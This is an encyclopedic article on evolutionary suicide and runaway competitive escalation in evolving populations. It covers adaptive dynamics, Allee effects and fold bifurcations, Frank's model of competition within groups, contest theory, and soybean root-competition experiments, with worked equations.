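# Evolutionary suicide and runaway competitive escalation in evolving populations

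## How natural selection can harm the population it acts on

Evolutionary suicide occurs when natural selection drives a viable population extinct by shifting its members' traits to values at which the population can no longer persist. It is the extreme case of a wider phenomenon, in which a trait that helps individuals outcompete their neighbours can spread even while it shrinks their population. Such traits often escalate, as tree height does, because each improvement in one individual raises the standard that others have to meet. Biologists have discussed the possibility since at least the 1930s and have modelled it mathematically since the 1990s.

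### Relative and absolute success

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in a heritable trait and the difference affects how many surviving offspring they leave. Absolute fitness is that number of offspring. If it stays above one, the type becomes more numerous. Relative fitness compares a type's offspring with those of the other types around it, and it settles whether the type's share of the population goes up or down. For asexual organisms, *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* gives the standard rule, in which p is a type's share, w its relative fitness and w̄ the population's average:

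p(next generation) = p(now) × w / w̄

Natural selection can increase a type's share of the population at the same rate whether the population is growing or shrinking. Suppose that 100 individuals of one type leave 1.1 surviving offspring each, and 900 of another type leave one each. The first type's share rises from 10% to about 10.9%, and the population grows from 1,000 to 1,010. If both offspring numbers are halved, to 0.55 and 0.5, the first type's share still rises to about 10.9%, but the population falls to 505.

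The halving in that example had an external cause. This section is about cases where the spread of the better type itself shrinks the population.

According to a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, natural selection improves average fitness. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that if fitness simply meant population growth, life today would multiply far faster than it did in the Triassic, which nobody believes. Fisher argued that the environment keeps deteriorating through mutation, geology and climate, which cancels the gains. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, add another cause, the population's own changing make-up, which Fisher seems not to have had in mind. Other members of the species are a large part of any individual's environment, so an advantage over them disappears once they all have it too,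 while the trait's drawbacks remain. Kokko also concludes that a population's reproductive output can decline when individuals improve their own fitness by exploiting members of their species.

### Darwin, Haldane and Hardin

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that "Natural selection will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself", because selection works only for the good of each. He later softened the sentence, and the 1872 version on Darwin Online excludes only structures more injurious than beneficial to their owner. Read strictly, even the 1859 wording concerns the individual and leaves open whether selection can harm the population. A few lines later, Darwin wrote that selection tends only to make each being as perfect as, or slightly more perfect than, the other inhabitants of its country. His example was the native species of New Zealand, which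 were perfect compared with one another but were rapidly giving way to plants and animals from Europe.

In *The Causes of Evolution*, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1932) argued that most Darwinian reasoning hides a fallacy, the assumption that selection must always leave organisms better able to cope with their surroundings. He accepted that this holds for a rare and scattered species, whose members struggle only against other species and the physical environment. But once a species becomes fairly dense, its members compete with one another, and traits that help the winners can be "ultimately disastrous for the species". He thought that adaptations to this competition divert energy from other functions, much as armaments and tariffs absorb national wealth.

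Haldane had better evidence from pollen than from animals. He cited fossil lineages that grew enormous horns and spines before they died out, and the peacock's cumbersome tail, but conceded that all such cases were "somewhat uncertain". Settling the peacock's case would require the offspring counts and life expectancies of long-tailed and short-tailed birds in the wild. In plants, far more pollen grains usually land on a flower than it has ovules to fertilise, so the grains compete to reach the ovules first. In one cross of evening primroses, a plant that made two kinds of pollen in equal numbers fathered 254 offspring of one type and 93 of the other, because one kind of pollen tube grew more slowly. Haldane inferred that a gene that greatly speeds up pollen tubes will spread even if it moderately harms the adult plant, though the cross showed only the competition between pollen grains and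 not the harm.

He also noticed that such an arrangement can become hard to reverse. He reckoned that for many flowering species, wind pollination would use less material than petals, scent and nectar. But a single plant that stopped attracting insects would lose out, because insects would deliver its neighbours' pollen before any of its own arrived on the wind.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the human version of this problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines herdsmen who share a pasture. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", because the owner of an extra animal keeps the whole gain from it, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but does 2 in damage, spread evenly. An owner who adds one bears 0.2 of the damage and comes out 0.8 ahead. If all ten add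 one, each gains 1 but bears 2 in damage, a net loss of 1.

Biologists now use "tragedy of the commons" for any collective loss that results when individuals overuse something shared or invest too little in it. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, regard evolutionary suicide as closely related, because genotypes that leave more offspring in the current environment spread and may make that environment worse once they are common. The comparison is limited because trees and bacteria, unlike herdsmen, cannot calculate or agree on a rule. Selection requires only heritable differences in how many descendants individuals leave.

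### Following evolution one mutant at a time

Haldane's argument was verbal. To find out when competition within a species reduces its numbers, theorists needed a method that tracks traits and population size together. Most models in this field use adaptive dynamics, which follows evolution as a series of small mutations, each tested in the environment created by the existing population. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes how the method grew out of both population dynamics and population genetics.

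The established type, called the resident, has some trait value x (body size, say). Its population is at equilibrium density, which sets the conditions any newcomer will meet, such as how much food is left over. A mutant with a slightly different value x′ is at first too rare to change those conditions. Its long-term growth rate per individual in the resident's environment is its invasion fitness, written f(x′, x). The mutant can spread if this value is positive and dies out if it is negative. The resident's own value, f(x, x), is always zero because a population at equilibrium neither grows nor shrinks. The threshold a mutant must exceed is therefore zero whether the resident population is large or tiny.

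The slope of invasion fitness at the resident's trait value is the selection gradient:

g(x) = ∂f(x′, x)/∂x′, evaluated at x′ = x

If g is positive, mutants with slightly larger values of the trait invade; if it is negative, mutants with slightly smaller ones do. As long as mutations are small and the gradient is not zero, a mutant that invades also displaces the resident completely, a rule that Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, sum up as "invasion implies fixation". The mutant becomes the new resident, the population settles at a new density, and the next mutant meets the altered conditions. Evolution in these models is a long staircase of such replacements. When the steps are rare and small, a smooth curve approximates the staircase. Dieckmann and Ferrière give its equation in the simplest form:

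dx/dt = ½ μ σ² N\*(x) g(x)

Here μ is the probability that an offspring is a mutant, σ² the variance of mutation sizes, and N\*(x) the equilibrium size of a population with trait x. Larger populations evolve faster because they produce more mutants. The direction of evolution depends only on g, so x need not evolve towards values at which N\* is high.

Evolution by small steps can stop only where the selection gradient is zero. If no mutant can invade at such a point, the trait value there is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), even if the population is doing poorly. As Dieckmann and Ferrière stress, an ESS usually does best only in the environment it creates. The species might be far more abundant at another trait value if mutants did not keep invading there. Some ESSs are also unreachable because small mutations lead away from them.

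Selection is frequency-dependent when one type's advantage over another depends on which types are common. It is optimizing when evolution always increases some single measure of the trait. Frequency dependence can rule out any such measure, as it does in male side-blotched lizards. Territorial males beat males that guard their mates, mate-guarders beat sneakers, and sneakers beat territorial males, so no single measure can increase every time one strategy replaces another. Frequency-dependent selection can still be optimizing in some models, but Dieckmann and Ferrière expect optimizing selection to be very rare in nature.

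### A mutant that wins and leaves fewer survivors

A type's carrying capacity is the density at which births and deaths balance in a population of that type alone. A calculation shows how a mutant with a lower carrying capacity can take over. It uses a simplified form of a model by the ecologists Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

The resident has a carrying capacity of 1,000. The mutant would reach only 900 on its own, because it spends part of its food on a structure that is useful only against rivals. In return, each resident weighs on the mutant as only 0.8 of a competitor, while each mutant weighs on the resident as 1.25. An uncrowded individual of either type multiplies at a rate of 0.9 a year, and crowding reduces the rate in proportion:

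growth per individual = 0.9 × (1 − competitors felt / own carrying capacity)

- Residents at their equilibrium of 1,000 grow at 0.9 × (1 − 1,000/1,000) = 0.
- A rare mutant among them grows at 0.9 × (1 − 800/900) = 0.1, or about 10% a year.
- The mutants therefore spread, displace the residents and settle at 900.
- A rare individual of the old type would now grow at 0.9 × (1 − 1,125/1,000) = −0.11, so the old type cannot come back.

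The better competitor won, and the population lost a tenth of its members. If each later mutant stands in the same relation to its predecessor, its invasion fitness is again 0.1, so selection never weakens as the population shrinks. The density falls to about 349 after ten replacements, about 122 after twenty, and about 5 after fifty.

The general condition is just as simple. Let each unit of the trait x multiply the carrying capacity by e^(−k), and let a mutant with trait x′ feel each resident as e^(−a(x′ − x)) competitors. With r as the uncrowded growth rate, invasion fitness works out as

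f(x′, x) = r × (1 − e^(−(a − k)(x′ − x)))

and the selection gradient as g = r(a − k). The trait increases whenever a is larger than k, that is, whenever competitive advantage rises faster with the trait than carrying capacity falls. In the example a is about 0.22 and k about 0.11. The density itself has dropped out of the condition altogether, which is why a population of 5 is under the same pressure as a population of 1,000. Real traits would rarely keep such a constant exchange rate. Costs often become steeper as a trait grows, and where k catches up with a, the escalation stops.

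### When sparse populations fail

The population density in the example never reaches zero, however long it runs. Sudden extinction requires an Allee effect, in which individual growth or survival falls when the population becomes sparse. This can happen because mates are hard to find or, as Vitale and Kisdi explain, because of predators. Each prey animal is in more danger when prey are scarce, because most predators are then searching rather than busy with prey they have already caught.

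A strong Allee effect gives a population two stable states, one at a healthy density and one at zero, with a threshold in between. An equation that Parvinen and Dieckmann use provides an example. Births per individual are bN/(1 + N), which shrinks towards zero as the density N does, and deaths per individual are 0.2 + 0.2N (the values are again illustrative, and density is in arbitrary units). With b = 0.9, births and deaths balance at N = 2 and at N = 0.5. A population that starts above 0.5 settles at 2, while one that starts below 0.5 dies out.

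When b falls to 0.82, the stable density drops to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 0.73. At b = 0.8 they meet at N = 1. Below 0.8, deaths exceed births at every density, and every population dies out. A change in the number or stability of a system's long-term states as a parameter or trait passes a critical value is called a bifurcation. This one is a fold bifurcation, in which a stable state and a threshold merge and vanish. If b depends on an evolving trait, the trait value that brings b down to 0.8 is the extinction boundary, beyond which a population made up of a single type cannot persist. At the boundary the density is still 1, half of what it was at b = 0.9.

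### Deterioration, collapse and suicide

Theorists distinguish three ways in which selection can harm a population. The differences are easiest to see in a plot of equilibrium density against the trait under selection.

In evolutionary deterioration, the curve slopes smoothly downward and selection moves the population along it, as in the worked example, so density declines gradually. Selection alone never drives the population extinct, but once the population is small, an accident such as a hard winter or a run of failed births is likely to wipe it out eventually.

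In evolutionary collapse, a population has two stable densities, one high and one low, over a middle range of trait values. Selection shifts the trait in a high-density population until the high-density equilibrium disappears at a fold. The population then falls abruptly to the much lower density and persists there. Dercole, Ferrière and Rinaldi (2002), in *Ecological Bistability and Evolutionary Reversals under Asymmetrical Competition*, modeled this with adult body size as the trait. The selection gradient is r′(x) + βN, where r′(x) is the (negative) effect of size on reproduction and βN is the benefit of winning contests, which grows with density N. At high density, this benefit can outweigh the loss in reproduction, and bodies get larger. After a collapse N is small, so the gradient can turn negative and select for smaller bodies again.

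In evolutionary suicide, the curve of equilibrium population density against the evolving trait has a stable upper branch and an unstable lower branch, the Allee threshold. The branches meet in a fold at the extinction boundary, beyond which the only equilibrium is zero. In models of this kind, selection can carry a population across the boundary only if density drops abruptly there rather than declining smoothly to zero. The last replacement begins like the earlier ones. A mutant with a trait just beyond the boundary can grow while residents are abundant, since they keep the density up. As the mutant spreads, the residents disappear and the density falls below what the mutant itself needs. A fold alone is not enough to cause evolutionary suicide. Vitale and Kisdi show a case in which the density curve has a fold, but the selection gradient there points the other way and the population evolves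 away from the boundary.

Ferriere and Legendre (2013), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory*, similarly distinguish successive replacements that gradually erode a population from a single replacement that ruins it at once. The difference matters for monitoring a species, because gradual deterioration appears in population counts long before extinction, whereas a population one step from a fold bifurcation may still be fairly dense.

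Matsuda and Abrams published two papers on these processes in 1994. One, on competition between unequal rivals, has "runaway evolution to self-extinction" in its title, but population density in its model never reaches zero, so by the definitions above it describes deterioration. The other concerns prey that forage less and less to avoid predators, and Vitale and Kisdi credit it with the earliest example of evolutionary suicide proper. The term "evolutionary suicide" goes back to Régis Ferrière in 2000, and in 2003 Colleen Webb called the same process "Darwinian extinction".

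Researchers have never used these terms consistently. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* lists "tragedy of the commons" as another name for selection-driven extinction, although many such tragedies shrink the population without wiping it out. Dieckmann and Ferrière allow "stochastic evolutionary suicide" as a loose label for deterioration or collapse that ends in accidental extinction. "Evolutionary suicide" is still used in its strict sense in *A Hamilton-Jacobi approach for the evolutionary dynamics of a model*, where Gárriz and Mirrahimi (2025) apply it to a population whose members pass genes directly to one another, and whose dominant trait gradually evolves into a maladapted one until the population is extinct.

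## How costly competitive traits escalate

Competition can waste much of what a group produces even while the number of competitors stays the same. *Demography and the tragedy of the commons* (Frank, 2011) quantifies this loss with a simple model, illustrated by microbes that infect a host. Each microbe can secrete a molecule that benefits all of them, for instance by interfering with the host's immune system, or it can save the resources and outgrow its neighbours.

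### Competing for a share of the group's output

Let z be an individual's competitive effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Z be the average effort in its group. The individual's share of the group's output is proportional to z/Z. The output itself is proportional to 1 − Z, because members that put more into competing produce less. Fitness is the product of the two:

w = (z/Z) × (1 − Z)

Suppose both members of a pair have an effort of 0.1, so each has a fitness of 0.9. If a mutation raises one member's effort to 0.2, the pair's average effort becomes 0.15. The mutant's fitness rises to about 1.13, and its partner's falls to about 0.57. The pair's combined fitness has fallen from 1.8 to 1.7, but the mutant has higher fitness than members of unchanged pairs, so its type spreads.

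Escalation stops when a little more effort no longer pays. Extra effort wins a larger share, which adds to fitness at the rate (1 − Z)/Z. It also goes together with a higher group average, and each unit of that average costs 1/Z. The link between an individual's effort and its group's average is the relatedness r, which is high when neighbours tend to carry the same trait. The gain and the loss balance when

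(1 − Z)/Z = r/Z

and hence when Z = 1 − r. At this stable effort, the group's output is r. If all members behave identically, r is 1 and the stable effort is zero. In that case, as *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011) explains, nobody can outcompete a neighbour, and the only way to gain is to increase what everyone shares.

At the other extreme are groups of strangers. Relatedness is still above zero there, because in this model, as Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, specifies, r is an individual's relatedness to a group that includes itself. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* gives the conversion for a group of n:

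r = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × relatedness to the other members

If the others are unrelated, r is 1/n, so the stable effort is 1 − 1/n and output falls to 1/n of its maximum. Two rivals lose half of their potential output, and ten lose nine-tenths. One member of the group of ten can do little to change this. All ten have an effort of 0.9 and a fitness of 0.1. If one reduced its effort to 0.8, its own fitness would drop by about 1%, while each of the other nine would gain about 11%.

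Competitive effort stays below 1 in groups of any size. The reward for extra effort within a group is 9 when average effort is 0.1, but only 0.11 when it is 0.9, because heavy competition leaves little to divide. According to *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), the loss from extra effort in selection among groups stays at 1.

In *Kin selection and virulence in the evolution of protocells and parasites*, Frank (1994) also tested the formula by simulating 1,000 protocells, simple bags of genes that may have preceded true cells. A cell's chance of reproducing was proportional to 1 − Z, and a gene copy's chance of replicating within the cell was proportional to z/Z. After 15,000 generations of settling in and 15,000 of measurement, the average effort was generally within about 0.01 of 1 − r.

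The same paper gives a formula for how quickly mixing between hosts reduces relatedness. With ten parasites per host and a tenth of them moving in each generation, r is only about 0.37, so the stable effort is already 0.63. With complete mixing, r falls to 1/10, the value for ten unrelated parasites sharing a host.

The basic model includes only the immediate damage. Frank's 2011 paper adds colonies that grow for several generations before they send out migrants, so that early competition also lowers the colony's later chances of survival. The ratio of restraint to competition changes from r : (1 − r) to r(1 + γ) : (1 − r), where γ measures this delayed damage. With r at 0.1 and γ at 2, the stable level of restraint rises from 0.1 to 0.25, but most of the possible output is still wasted.

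Frank's solution also assumes that every individual competes with the same effort. *The evolution of competition and policing* applies the fitness formula to families of full and half siblings and finds many stable states in which extreme competitors coexist with milder ones. The value 1 − r is therefore a more reliable guide to average effort than to any individual's effort.

### The same loss in economic contests

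Economists study a close parallel in contest theory, which deals with rivals who spend resources to win a prize. It began with work by Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger on rent-seeking, the pursuit of privileges such as import licences that creates nothing new. de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, give Tullock's formula for the chance that a contestant who spends s₁ beats one who spends s₂:

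chance of winning = s₁^γ / (s₁^γ + s₂^γ)

Here γ instead measures how strongly spending decides the outcome. When γ is 1, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If n contestants compete for a prize worth V and nobody gets their spending back, a contestant's expected gain is V times their share of the spending, minus what they spent. When every contestant maximises their own expected gain, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Two contestants each spend a quarter of the prize's value, using up half of it in total, while ten spend 9% each and use up 90%. Economists call this loss the dissipation of the prize.

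The remainder is V/n, the same fraction as in Frank's model. The match is exact because Frank's formula multiplies out to w = z/Z − z, which is a share of a fixed prize minus the individual's own effort. Unrelated microbes in a group and competing lobbyists can therefore face the same game, although lobbyists can calculate how much effort to make, while in microbes that level evolves by trial and error through selection.

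The share of the prize that contestants use up depends on γ as well as on the number of rivals. If γ is 0.5, so that spending counts for less, two contestants use up only a quarter of the prize. If γ is 2, they use up all of it. This effort is wasted only if it disappears. In the simulations of de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues, the winner collects the loser's stake, so fights redistribute wealth without destroying any.

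### Escalation that shrinks the population

Frank's model has no population density, so it cannot tell a wasteful population from a vanishing one. The worked example in the previous section, a simplified form of Matsuda and Abrams's model, tracked both trait and density. In the general form, which Dieckmann and Ferrière set out, two functions describe the effects of a competitive trait such as body size:

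α(x′, x) = e^(−A(x′ − x))

K(x) = K₀ e^(−C(x))

The first is the competitive weight of one resident of size x on an individual of size x′. The function A is positive for individuals larger than the residents and negative for smaller ones. The second is the carrying capacity. C, the cost of size, is never negative and grows without limit as size does.

The earlier condition that a must be larger than k becomes a comparison of slopes. Selection favours larger bodies whenever A rises more steeply at zero than C does at the current size. If that holds at every size, bodies grow without limit. Carrying capacity then falls towards zero but never reaches it, because each replacement removes only a fraction of the population.

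The decline also slows, because the speed of evolution is proportional to density. If both slopes are constant, each halving of the population takes twice as long as the one before. A population that took 1,000 generations to fall from 1,000 to 500 would take 2,000 more to reach 250 and another 4,000 to reach 125.

Without an Allee effect, only chance events can drive such a population extinct. Dieckmann and Ferrière credit Andrea Mathias and Éva Kisdi with demonstrating chance extinction in 2002, using a simulation that tracked individuals.

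In a related model, the outcome depends strongly on population size. Mathias and Kisdi (1999), in *Evolutionary Branching and Coexistence of Germination Strategies*, studied annual plants that differ in the fraction of seeds that germinate each year. Two strategies could coexist permanently in an infinite population. In finite populations, a run of bad years eventually wiped out the strategy that germinated more readily, because seedlings die in bad years and most dormant seeds survive. This happened much sooner when the population's maximum seed crop was 10,000 times smaller. The other strategy survived, so chance eliminated one type in this model rather than the whole population.

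### Rising costs and thinning populations

Escalation ends if the cost of size rises more and more steeply. If the competitive advantage has a constant slope a and the cost of size x is C(x) = x²/2, whose slope is x, selection favors larger size until x equals a. The carrying capacity at that point is K₀ e^(−a²/2). If K₀ is a million and a is 2, about 135,000 individuals remain. If a is 4, only about 335 remain, and the population could be in almost as much danger of extinction as if escalation had never stopped.

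The other brake is the thinning of the population itself, which leaves fewer rivals to beat. Kisdi (1999), in *Evolutionary Branching under Asymmetric Competition*, analysed both brakes in a model with a different growth formula. An individual of size x multiplies at the rate ρ(x) when it has no competitors, and each competitor subtracts an amount that depends on the difference in size. For competitors of equal size this amount is α(0), so a population of one type settles at the density N = ρ(x)/α(0). The selection gradient has the same two parts as in Dercole and colleagues' model of collapse, a cost in growth and a benefit that rises with density:

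g(x) = ρ′(x) + |α′(0)| × N

The second term, the relief from competition, therefore shrinks as the population thins.

In one of Kisdi's examples, the growth rate is 1 − x, so each unit of size x always lowers it by 1. At x = 0, the population density is about 0.92 and the benefit of extra size is about 1.82 per unit, so larger mutants invade. At x = 0.45, the density has dropped to about 0.50 and the benefit to 1, which exactly offsets the reduction in growth rate. Escalation stops there because the population has thinned.

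The same thinning of the population does not reduce competition in Matsuda and Abrams's model, because a lower carrying capacity strengthens each remaining competitor's effect on the others. At equilibrium, members of a small population therefore face as much competition as those of a large one. Which assumption is better depends on the trait. Larger body size is closer to Matsuda and Abrams's assumption, since bigger animals need more food and fewer of them can exhaust the same supply. If the trait is a heavy weapon that lowers its bearer's fertility, Kisdi's assumption is closer, because the weapon does not necessarily make the animal eat more.

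In Kisdi's model, runaway evolution can still occur if extra size always reduces growth by a smaller percentage than it reduces competition. But if growth would fall to zero at some maximum size, escalation must stop before that size, because a fixed loss becomes an ever larger percentage of the remaining growth.

Crowding does not always favour larger bodies. *Optimal body size, density‐dependent selection gradients, and phenotypic variance under asymmetric competition* models animals that compete for a limited number of territories. In this model, selection for size can be weaker at higher density, and size can gradually lose its connection with winning. A larger population therefore does not reliably indicate stronger pressure to escalate.

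### Several end points and coexisting types

A population that stops escalating may still split in two. In Kisdi's example, the stopping point at x = 0.45 is a branching point, where both slightly larger and slightly smaller mutants can invade. Whether both can invade depends on the shape of the competition function. Both have an advantage over the current size if each further increase in size reduces competition by more than the last, while each further decrease adds less competition than the last.

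In Kisdi's calculation, the two branches evolve towards sizes of −0.32 and 0.49 on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. The larger type stays close to the old stopping point, while the smaller one moves well away from it and then branches again. Members of the smaller type lose contests against large individuals but avoid the disadvantages of being large. Later coevolution can also eliminate one of the branches.

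Kisdi describes earlier models in which much smaller mutants can completely replace a population of large individuals, after which escalation starts again from a small size. Small mutational steps cannot cause this, because moderately smaller individuals would still have most of the disadvantages of large size and would lose their contests.

More outcomes are possible when two species compete. *On Evolution under Asymmetric Competition* (Law, Marrow and Dieckmann, 1996) models the evolution of body size in two species whose members risk death in encounters, especially with larger opponents, but whose basic death rate also rises with size. When the inequality between species was fairly weak, evolution had a single end point. Stronger inequality could produce several end points, with the starting sizes determining which one the species reached. It could also produce endless cycles in body size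 or drive one species extinct. Where both species reached an end point, only one was at an ESS. The other was at a fitness minimum, so slightly larger or smaller mutants could invade it.

Law and colleagues mention the *Anolis* lizards of the Lesser Antilles as a possible natural parallel. Fossils suggest that coexisting species gradually became smaller. On one interpretation, the larger species shrinks faster and eventually drives the smaller one extinct, after which another large species arrives from the mainland. This fits the predicted cycles and losses better than it fits runaway growth, since the lizards were getting smaller.

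### Tree height and root competition

Tall tree trunks may be an example of wasteful escalation. A tree gets more light by growing taller than its neighbours, but a forest does not receive more sunlight when all its trees grow taller. The resources a tree uses to grow its trunk are also unavailable for making seeds. The University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* calls height and extra fine roots "competitive overinvestments" when they help the individual but reduce the productivity of the group.

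Breeding trees for shortness would take centuries, so the more practical evidence comes from crops. *Does a tragedy of the commons due to individual competition* points out that the dwarf cereals of the Green Revolution compete less well for light than tall varieties but helped to raise yields. In American maize, smaller tassels, which produce the pollen, made plants less successful as fathers but contributed significantly to higher yields from the 1960s onwards. If breeders can raise a field's output by making plants less competitive, natural selection had probably kept that output lower than it could have been.

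*Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* explains the success of short-stemmed cereals in terms of relatedness and group selection, though breeders probably never set out to make plants cooperate. In Frank's terms, natural selection favours plants with a high z/Z, whereas breeders who keep seed from the best plots select for a high 1 − Z. Short stems also keep heavily fertilised plants from falling over, so the cereals' success is not a clean measure of the harm done by competition.

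Root competition can be tested more directly. For *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition* (2001), Gersani, Brown and colleagues grew soybeans in a glasshouse. Some plants, the owners, each had their own soil. Others grew in pairs that shared twice as much soil and nutrients, so the supply per plant was the same. A plant in shared soil can take nutrients that its neighbour would otherwise get, so extra roots benefit the individual even if they add little to the pair's total supply.

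The sharing plants grew 85% more root mass than the owners, but the owners produced 30% more seed by dry mass. Owners averaged 8.70 pods and sharers 7.66, a difference of only about 14%, so the owners' pods must also have held about 14% more seed by mass on average.

The sharers' yield was about 77% of the owners'. Frank's formula would predict 50% for two unrelated rivals, but it assumes that each unit of effort reduces production by the same amount, which may not be true of soybean roots. The experiment also measured how plants respond to shared soil within one lifetime, so it shows how much an existing competitive response reduces yield but not how that response evolved.

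Other plant ecologists objected that the design confounded competition with pot volume. Each plant had the same share of soil, but a sharing plant could spread its roots through twice as much soil as an owner. Plants often grow more roots in larger pots even when they are alone, so the extra 85% might have been a response to space. Putting each pair in a pot of the owners' size would remove this difference but would also halve the soil per plant. A more informative control would be a single plant in the large pot with only one plant's nutrients. If it grew as many roots and as few seeds as the sharers, pot volume could explain the result without competition.

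One defence of the theory is that it does not require plants to recognise a neighbour. Growing into any available soil could be a competitive trait that helps a plant when it shares soil but is wasteful when every plant does it. If so, the original comparison is a weaker test of the theory, because a response to soil volume would look the same as a response to competition.

O'Brien (2009), a co-author of the soybean study, continued to defend the explanation and put the usual loss of seed yield at 20–30% in crops such as soybeans and peas. The original result is within that range. Repeating that result strengthens the case that sharing soil reduces yield, but it would not show why if the later experiments changed pot volume in the same way.

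Researchers have since tried other designs. Botany One's *Two plants in a pot, intraspecific root competition in soybean and sunflower* describes using split pots, and Miller (2014), in *Identifying Sources of the Tragedy of the Commons in Root Competition*, combined a spatial simulation with plants in a transparent growth medium. The effect varies between species, with some putting more into their roots when a neighbour is present and others putting in less.

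## How gradual evolution leads to sudden extinction

Soybeans and trees survive their wasteful competition. But in a model by Parvinen and Dieckmann that is simple enough to work through by hand, competing consumers evolve to harvest a living resource more and more intensively, until both the consumers and the resource die out.

### Consumers that overharvest their resource

The model follows two densities, N for the resource and C for the consumers:

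dN/dt = N × (aN/(1 + N) − d − d̃N) − sNC

dC/dt = esNC − (m + m̃C) × C

The resource has the same form of Allee effect as the example in the first section, with births per individual of aN/(1 + N). Its deaths per individual are d + d̃N, which rises with crowding. Consumers also remove the resource at a total rate of sNC, where s, their harvesting intensity, is the evolving trait. They turn their harvest into offspring with efficiency e and die at a basic rate m, plus an extra rate m̃C from direct competition with one another. Parvinen and Dieckmann set a = 18, d = 1, d̃ = 8, e = 0.9, m = 0.1 and m̃ = 6.

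Without consumers, the resource's births and deaths balance at N = 1 and at N = 0.125. A population that starts above 0.125 settles at 1, while one that starts below 0.125 dies out.

With consumers present, both growth rates have to be zero at a steady state. The second equation then gives C = (0.9sN − 0.1)/6. Putting this into the first equation for s = 3 leaves a quadratic:

9.35N² − 7.7N + 0.95 = 0

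The solutions are N ≈ 0.67, with C ≈ 0.29, and N ≈ 0.15, with C ≈ 0.05. The denser state is stable, while the sparser one is unstable and separates starting densities that lead to recovery from those that lead to extinction.

A mutant consumer with harvesting intensity s′ meets the resource density N\* and consumer density C\* that the residents have set. Its invasion fitness is

f(s′, s) = es′N\* − m − m̃C\*

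Mutant and resident die at the same rate and differ only in their harvests, so fitness always rises with s′. Since the resident's fitness is zero, the formula simplifies to eN\*(s′ − s), and the selection gradient is eN\*. At s = 3 the gradient is about 0.61. It shrinks as the resource declines but stays positive while any resource is left. Like Hardin's herdsmen, each consumer gains by taking more, even as the shared resource runs down.

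The same calculation for other harvesting intensities shows where this leads:

| Harvesting intensity s | Resource, stable state | Consumers, stable state | Resource, unstable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4.283 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

At s ≈ 4.283 the stable and unstable states merge in a fold bifurcation, and beyond it the population can only settle at zero. The selection gradient at the bifurcation is still about 0.26, so selection pushes the population past it.

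One ordinary mutant is enough to cause the final collapse. Suppose the residents have s = 4.28, just inside the boundary at 4.283, with the resource at about 0.31. A mutant with s′ = 4.30 has an invasion fitness of about 0.9 × 0.31 × 0.02, or 0.0055, so it spreads slowly. In these equations, a mixture of consumers affects the resource exactly as a uniform population with the same average intensity would, and the average crosses the boundary when mutants make up only about a sixth of the consumers. The resource then declines until it is below 0.125, where it would die out even if every consumer vanished, and the consumers starve.

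The extinction is sudden only on the evolutionary timescale. Dieckmann and Ferrière point out that population density still takes a while to fall to zero on the ecological timescale.

Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that the decline before a fold could give population managers an early warning. In this example, the warning depends on which population they count, because the resource declines from the start while the consumers become more numerous until s is about 3.1. Most of the decline also comes late. Between s = 4 and the boundary, harvesting intensity increases by only 7%, while the resource falls by about a third and the consumers by almost as much.

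Sudden extinction here depends on the Allee effect in the resource. If the resource instead grew logistically and could recover from any density, the equations would have a single steady state with both populations present, however large s became. Increasingly intensive harvesting would then cause evolutionary deterioration, reducing both populations without eliminating either.

### Why selection turns back from a smooth decline to zero

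The consumers in this example vanish from a density well above zero, as a theorem shows they must in a wide class of models. Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann proved it for populations spread over many habitat patches in *Evolutionary Suicide and Evolution of Dispersal in Structured Metapopulations* (2000; journal version 2002). They showed that if the equilibrium density falls continuously to zero as a trait approaches the extinction boundary, selection moves the trait away from that boundary. Gyllenberg and Parvinen extended the result to other deterministic models in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (2001).

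The argument takes four steps:

1. Close to such a boundary, residents are so rare that they barely affect the environment. A mutant there grows almost as if it were alone.
2. Alone in an empty environment, a type increases if its trait value lies on the viable side of the boundary and dwindles if it lies on the other side.
3. Mutants on the viable side can therefore invade residents at the boundary, while mutants beyond it cannot.
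4. The selection gradient at the boundary thus points back towards viable trait values, and the population evolves towards higher density.

Dieckmann and Ferrière give the same argument in algebra. Near a boundary x_c that density approaches smoothly, the growth rate per individual takes the form

r × ((x − x_c) − N/K)

where r and K are positive constants. A resident population settles at N\* = K(x − x_c), and putting this density into a mutant's growth rate gives f(x′, x) = r(x′ − x). With r = 1, K = 1,000 and x_c = 0, a resident with x = 0.05 has a density of 50. A mutant with x′ = 0.04, closer to the boundary, declines at 1% per unit of time, while one with x′ = 0.06 grows at 1% and takes the density up to 60.

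For a competitive trait, this is the same effect that restrains escalation in Kisdi's model, described in the previous section, as the population thins. Near zero density, an individual has hardly any rivals left to beat, but the trait still reduces its survival or reproduction as much as before.

In Matsuda and Abrams's model of ever larger bodies, population density approaches zero only as body size becomes infinite. The model is therefore not a counterexample, because it has no boundary at any finite size. Gyllenberg and colleagues note that Matsuda and Abrams recognised this, and that self-extinction could not occur in the model if the carrying capacity reached zero at a finite size.

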